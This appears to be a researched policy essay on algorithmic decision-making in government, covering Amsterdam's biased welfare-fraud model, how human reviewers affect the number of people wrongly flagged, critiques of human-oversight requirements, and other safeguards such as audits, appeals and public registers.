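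The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city had defined a fair model as one that wrongly flags the same share of each group. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than citizens, and applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

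The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose investigators had found problems in 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western ones. If each non-Western case with a problem counts as 5/6 of a case and each one without a problem counts as 1.25 cases, both kinds add up to 50. For Western cases the weights are swapped, so cases with a problem count as 1.25 and those without count as 5/6, and both kinds again add up to 50. The model then learns from data in which the two groups have problems equally often.

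In tests, reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants but widened others. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be flagged when they had done nothing wrong, and that gap grew. So did the difference in how reliable flags were for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city's tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and in 2023 the city began using Smart Check on real applications.

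According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, staff reviewed flagged applications in three steps. One employee checked whether an application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided. Staff received instructions and training on automation bias, and could refer applications that the model had not flagged.

In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications over a few months, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. Its bias had also changed direction.

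| Whom they wrongly flagged more often | Caseworkers | First model, in tests | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch citizens | Non-citizens, by 30% | Dutch citizens |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |

The model flagged too many people, probably because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports says the city could easily have raised the threshold. The reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones. Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot had about 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a gap of 22% would be only borderline significant.

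It is also unclear how well the pilot compared the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center account says a person reviewed the same applications at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city had to compare the pilot with caseworkers' results from an earlier period and different applicants. Randomly assigning half of the applications to caseworkers and half to the model would have avoided this problem.

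In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The project manager had wanted roughly another year to test and improve it. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

Stopping Smart Check was defensible, since the model had not delivered the benefits that were supposed to justify scoring every applicant. But the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said this was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has repeatedly postponed it. Its register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still describes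 it as fairer and more accurate than staff.

### Does the official matter as much as the model?

For people whom a model flags, simple arithmetic gives a first answer:

people wronged = false flags × chance that an official confirms a false flag

In the city, officials confirm 40% of the 1,400 false flags, so 560 people are wronged. If developers halve the number of false flags to 700, 280 people are wronged. The result is the same if officials instead halve the share of false flags they confirm, to 20%. In this sense, the official matters as much as the model. If officials have no power to override the model, all 1,400 people are wronged.

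This assumes that improving the model does not change how officials respond to it. They may check less carefully once they notice that it is usually right, as people in some automation experiments did. If the city halves the false flags but officials then confirm 60% of those that remain, 420 people are wronged instead of 560, which is only half the improvement the city expected. If officials confirmed 80%, 560 people would still be wronged.

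The confirmation rate can rise even if officials are as careful as before. Suppose half of the original 1,400 false flags came from obvious mistakes, such as another person's wages in the file, and half from subtle ones, such as misleading averages. Officials confirm 20% of the obvious mistakes (140 people) and 60% of the subtle ones (420 people), which makes 560. The number wronged after an improvement depends on which mistakes the developers fix:

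| Mistakes fixed | False flags left | Officials confirm | People wronged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 40% | 560 |
| All the obvious ones | 700 | 60% | 420 |
| All the subtle ones | 700 | 20% | 140 |

Both improvements halve the false flags, so a review of the model alone would rate them equally. But fixing the subtle mistakes protects far more people, because officials were already catching most of the obvious ones. Developers could use a test with planted errors of different kinds to decide which mistakes to fix first.

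The formula leaves out anyone the model fails to flag. In the city, that is 400 people who have been overpaid, and they may prefer not to be found. If the city used the same model to find people who needed help, however, missing those 400 would harm them, and officials who reviewed only flagged cases would never see them. Checking 500 of the 18,000 unflagged people at random would find only about 11 of the 400. That is enough to estimate roughly how many people the model misses, but most of them would still go without help. The Colorado teams avoided this problem because they discussed every report, whatever its score.

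The model therefore matters more when people are harmed because it missed them, or when the flag itself causes harm, for example by stopping payments before anyone reads the file. It also matters more when officials cannot change the output, as with Australia's home-care funding, or when they know nothing about the person beyond the score.

The official matters more when the file or the person can supply facts that the model lacks, as the new allegation did in Colorado. Review is also vital when the model is used to detect something rare. If only 1% of the city's recipients had been overpaid, halving the model's false positive rate would still leave about six in seven flags wrong, and the people wrongly flagged would depend on an official to notice the mistake.

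An agency should also consider whether the model or the official has more room for improvement. If the city's officials were so rushed that they confirmed 90% of false flags, 1,260 people would be wronged. Giving officials enough time to reduce that rate to 40% would spare 700 of those people. To spare as many by improving only the model, developers would have to eliminate 56% of its false flags without making officials any less careful.

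## Is a human reviewer a safeguard for citizens' rights?

Laws on government algorithms often rely on an official to catch the system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that officials usually cannot do this, and that requiring them to try can leave people worse protected. Green would instead make agencies prove that a system is fit to use before they adopt it.

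### Green's argument

Green examined 41 documents with official rules or guidance on human oversight: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about risk scores used in American criminal justice and child protection. Green sorted them into three approaches and objected to each.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | A token human step gets around the restriction, and a right to human review afterwards helps only those who ask for it |
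| Leave the decision to an official's discretion | 14 | People often follow wrong advice and reject correct advice |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and explaining the output does not make people better at spotting errors |

Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that these policies assign them. The policies still reassure politicians and the public, so agencies can adopt flawed systems with less resistance. When a system harms someone, its supplier and the agency's leaders can blame the official who used it. Green concludes that institutions, not individual reviewers, should have to justify using these systems.

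### Can officials do what these policies ask?

Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green doubts that training can fully solve this problem. The evidence includes a study in which London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

Green also argues that American judges usually make decisions worse when they override risk scores, because they detain many people whom the tool recommended releasing. This is weaker evidence, since a higher detention rate is a sign of error only if the tool's recommendations were right. A more troubling finding is that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

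Green acknowledges that some officials do catch errors, citing Allegheny County's screeners, who were less likely to follow scores that were wrong. Officials may also have reduced errors at Michigan's unemployment agency. According to the legal scholar Aziz Huq's Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, the agency's MiDAS software labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, about 85% of them wrongly. When officials worked with the software, about 44% of the fraud findings were wrong, which is still a terrible error rate. The officials may have handled different kinds of claim, so the comparison does not prove that they caused the improvement.

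Green's conclusion holds despite these exceptions. If human review works in some offices and fails in others, an agency that relies on it should have to show that it works in its own offices.

### Does a reviewer make a flawed system look acceptable?

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, but if it does, it raises the worries that led the court to insist on discretion.

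The Austrian ruling on the job-seeker algorithm also supports Green, because it relied on advisers' power to override the algorithm. But the Dutch court in the SyRI case was not reassured by a secret human check, so courts can recognize a weak safeguard. These cases also don't show how many agencies would have abandoned a system if they could not have added a reviewer.

Green argues that even perfect review could do harm if the system itself is unjust. Officers who caught every false facial recognition match would make mass surveillance more accurate and harder to oppose. Better evidence about reviewers cannot settle this objection, which is about what the government should be allowed to do.

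### Who takes the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had little control over an automated system. The term compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

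*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of the USS John McCain, an American destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards. Steering control could now move from one station to another by accident, and two helmsmen missed the on-screen text showing which station had control because it was so small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system. Nobody responsible for developing or deploying the original is known to have faced consequences.

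Green describes a similar response in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and commanding officer were disciplined. Although the investigators could have done better, they had not chosen the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Removing the reviewer would not necessarily make leaders more accountable. Robodebt's online phase had no reviewers, yet senior officials faced no corruption findings until 2026. But critics of Australia's aged-care tool, which assessors cannot override, have directed their complaints at the department and the minister. Without a reviewer, leaders have fewer people to blame, but outsiders still need the power to find out what those leaders knew.

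Green does not propose removing reviewers or excusing them from all responsibility. It would be fair to hold officials responsible for errors they had the authority, information and time to prevent. For other errors, the agency should record who approved the system and on what evidence.

### Green's two-stage proposal

First, the agency would write a justification for using the algorithm. Green would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For other uses, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how far it can trust the algorithm given what is at stake. Trust would require tests of accuracy and fairness on the task itself, and access to the code and training data.

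| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Officials decide; the algorithm may help if research shows a benefit | Officials decide without it |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all of the decision | Officials decide; the algorithm may help if research shows a benefit |

If officials will work with the algorithm, the agency must test the two together. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, then repeating them with practitioners. The agency could adopt the system only if the results suggested that it would improve decisions and that staff could oversee it. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring overrides for problems such as racial disparities.

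Second, the agency would publish its justification and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must report on the uses and effects of a surveillance technology and get the city council's consent. Federal agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final version takes the comments into account, as they already do for regulations.

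The tests would fill a gap, because none of the policies Green surveyed required agencies to study how staff would work with an algorithm before using it, and the EU's FRIA requires only a description of human oversight. The monitoring matters too, because a model can do much worse in use than in tests, as Amsterdam's welfare model did in its pilot.

Public approval protects people less reliably. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients opposed the project, but a vote of all residents might have supported it, since few of them would have been scored. Approval also depends on honest disclosure, which Australia's Cabinet did not receive about Robodebt.

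Green's proposal also doesn't scrutinize the existing process enough. When there is no good evidence that an algorithm would help, officials normally carry on deciding alone, even if nobody has tested their decisions. Amsterdam's caseworkers turned out to be biased too. An agency should have to measure its current errors as part of the justification. Otherwise, the burden of proof will protect citizens but also keep flawed human decision-making in place.

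### What is the official there to do?

Green's evidence mostly concerns officials' ability to correct errors. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible roles for a human and complain that policymakers rarely say which they have in mind. Five of the roles would need quite different tests in a benefits office:

| Role | What the official would do | A reasonable test |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Find errors and bias, and adapt the result to the case | How many planted errors does the official catch? |
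| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Can the office still pay claimants if the software fails? |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Can the claimant understand and challenge them? |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person | Has someone listened to the claimant before deciding? |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Did the official have the power to prevent the harm? |

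An official who catches few errors may still keep payments going when the system breaks down. But an agency cannot assume that one person will fill every role. An official who checks 20 flags a day has little time to listen to claimants, and one appointed mainly to answer for the outcome could become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to regulate the whole arrangement, including its design and training, instead of just adding a person to it.

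### Is a person owed human judgement?

Some philosophers and lawyers would want a human to decide even if a machine made fewer mistakes. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) bases this view on individual justice, the idea that decision-makers should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice.

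A model gives the same result to everyone with the same inputs. Adding inputs divides people into smaller groups, but the model still assesses each person using patterns found in other people's data. The Australian home-care algorithm treated a man with very poor sight like anyone else who could reach the toilet unaided. A person assessing him individually could ask about whatever made his situation different, including things nobody had thought to put on the form.

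Sabera's *Beyond “Fairness”* makes a related argument about criminal justice, that using predictions to punish people infringes their right to be treated as individuals, however fair and accurate the predictions are. A Jotwell review of work by Brennan-Marquez and Henderson discusses another argument, that anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the law they apply. Unlike software, a benefits official could one day lose their job and have to claim benefits.

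These arguments do not justify a token reviewer. An official who spends two minutes confirming a score gives the claimant no more individual justice than the software does. Officials also generalise, as they did at DUO when they treated students in student houses as less suspicious. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that algorithms rely too much on facts that can be counted, and that people often review algorithmic output badly.

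Binns raises two further problems. Individual justice can conflict with consistency, because two officials may weigh the same circumstances differently. It can also be distributed unequally, if some people get a human's careful attention and others get only the algorithm.

### The case for consistency

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and rejects such a right, even though its opening case seems to call for one. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

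The first argument for a right to a human decision is accuracy, but Huq replies that human review often adds more errors than it removes. The second is a person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, but new facts can't help if the law makes only a fixed list of facts relevant. The third is that the state should give reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq answers that designers build reasons into an algorithm, while many human decisions come with none. The last is the imbalance of power between citizens and the state, which individuals acting separately are unlikely to correct by using a right to a human decision.

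Huq's best evidence for limiting discretion comes from American sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial gaps grew as well.

But a rule can be consistently wrong, as Robodebt's averaging was, so consistency does not justify banning overrides altogether, as with the aged-care tool. The Michigan figures are also in tension with Huq's claim that human review tends to add errors, although Huq notes that the real question in Michigan was whether any affordable system could detect fraud accurately.

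Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one, covering due process, privacy and equality. Huq would not let machines make moral judgements or predict things for which there is no good measure. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a response to the article, describes the aim as better decisions, whether by humans or machines. Such a right would protect most people, but it offers little to someone like Taylor, whom even a well-calibrated system could flag by mistake. She would still need a way to get her own case corrected.

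### Safeguards outside the single decision

An agency can protect people in ways that do not depend on the official who handles the flag. In the city example, officials confirm 540 correct flags and 560 wrong ones, so the city sends 1,100 demands for money, about half of them mistaken.

| Safeguard | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and reasons | Wrong facts that the person recognises | Faults in the model that affect many people |
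| Appeal | Mistakes in the cases of people who appeal | Mistakes that people accept or cannot contest |
| Independent audit | Patterns of error and discrimination | Anything outside the auditor's access or brief |
| Sampling of unflagged cases | People the model overlooks, and biased selection | Mistakes officials make about flagged people |
| Public register | Systems that nobody outside knew about | Errors in individual cases |
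| Power to suspend | None by itself, but it stops known errors from spreading | Errors that nobody has reported |

**Notice and reasons.** A claimant who learns that the city used €900 of somebody else's wages can object. This was much harder for Robodebt's recipients because their notices did not explain the debt. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found in experiments with 4,250 participants that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. That finding is not evidence that reasons make decisions more accurate, and a convincing explanation might persuade someone to accept a wrong decision.

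**Appeal.** If a tenth of the 560 people wrongly told to repay money appeal and win, the city corrects 56 cases and leaves 504 uncorrected. Huq warns in *Psyche* that people with more money or education may be more likely to appeal, and that some of them will win when they should not. Appeals exposed mistakes in both the DUO and Robodebt cases, but did not stop Robodebt. Human involvement can also slow decisions, and Daly notes in *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice* that adding people to protect claimants is ironic if the delay causes them hardship.

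**Independent audit.** Huq prefers a compulsory audit or an ombudsman to individual lawsuits, because complaints give a partial picture. An auditor who investigated 100 randomly chosen demands from the city would find that about 51 were wrong, and could conclude that roughly 41% to 61% of all the demands were. Outside investigators found serious problems in Rotterdam and at DUO, but Australia's Ombudsman wrongly cleared Robodebt in 2017.

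Random checks of unflagged cases are the only safeguard here that offers a systematic way to find people the model has missed. Britain's benefits department already samples claims at random, so the method is practical on a large scale. There is no comparable evidence on how often agencies use the results to improve a model.

Journalists and equality bodies can use a public register of algorithms to decide what to investigate, but only if it is complete and accurate. Britain's register had few entries by early 2025, and Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check still contains claims that the pilot's results did not support.

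**Power to suspend.** Suspending an algorithm can protect everyone it affects at once, including people who never complain. Authorities stopped the Austrian job-seeker algorithm and the Amsterdam and Rotterdam welfare models, but these cases don't show that agencies usually act in time. The city could make delay less likely by deciding in advance to stop sending demands if an audit finds that more than, say, one in ten are wrong, and by letting someone outside the fraud team enforce that limit.

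If the city suspended only the model and had the same officials check 2,000 people at random, they would wrongly tell 760 people to repay, compared with 560 when the model is in use. To protect people, the city would have to stop demanding repayment until it had fixed how officials decide.
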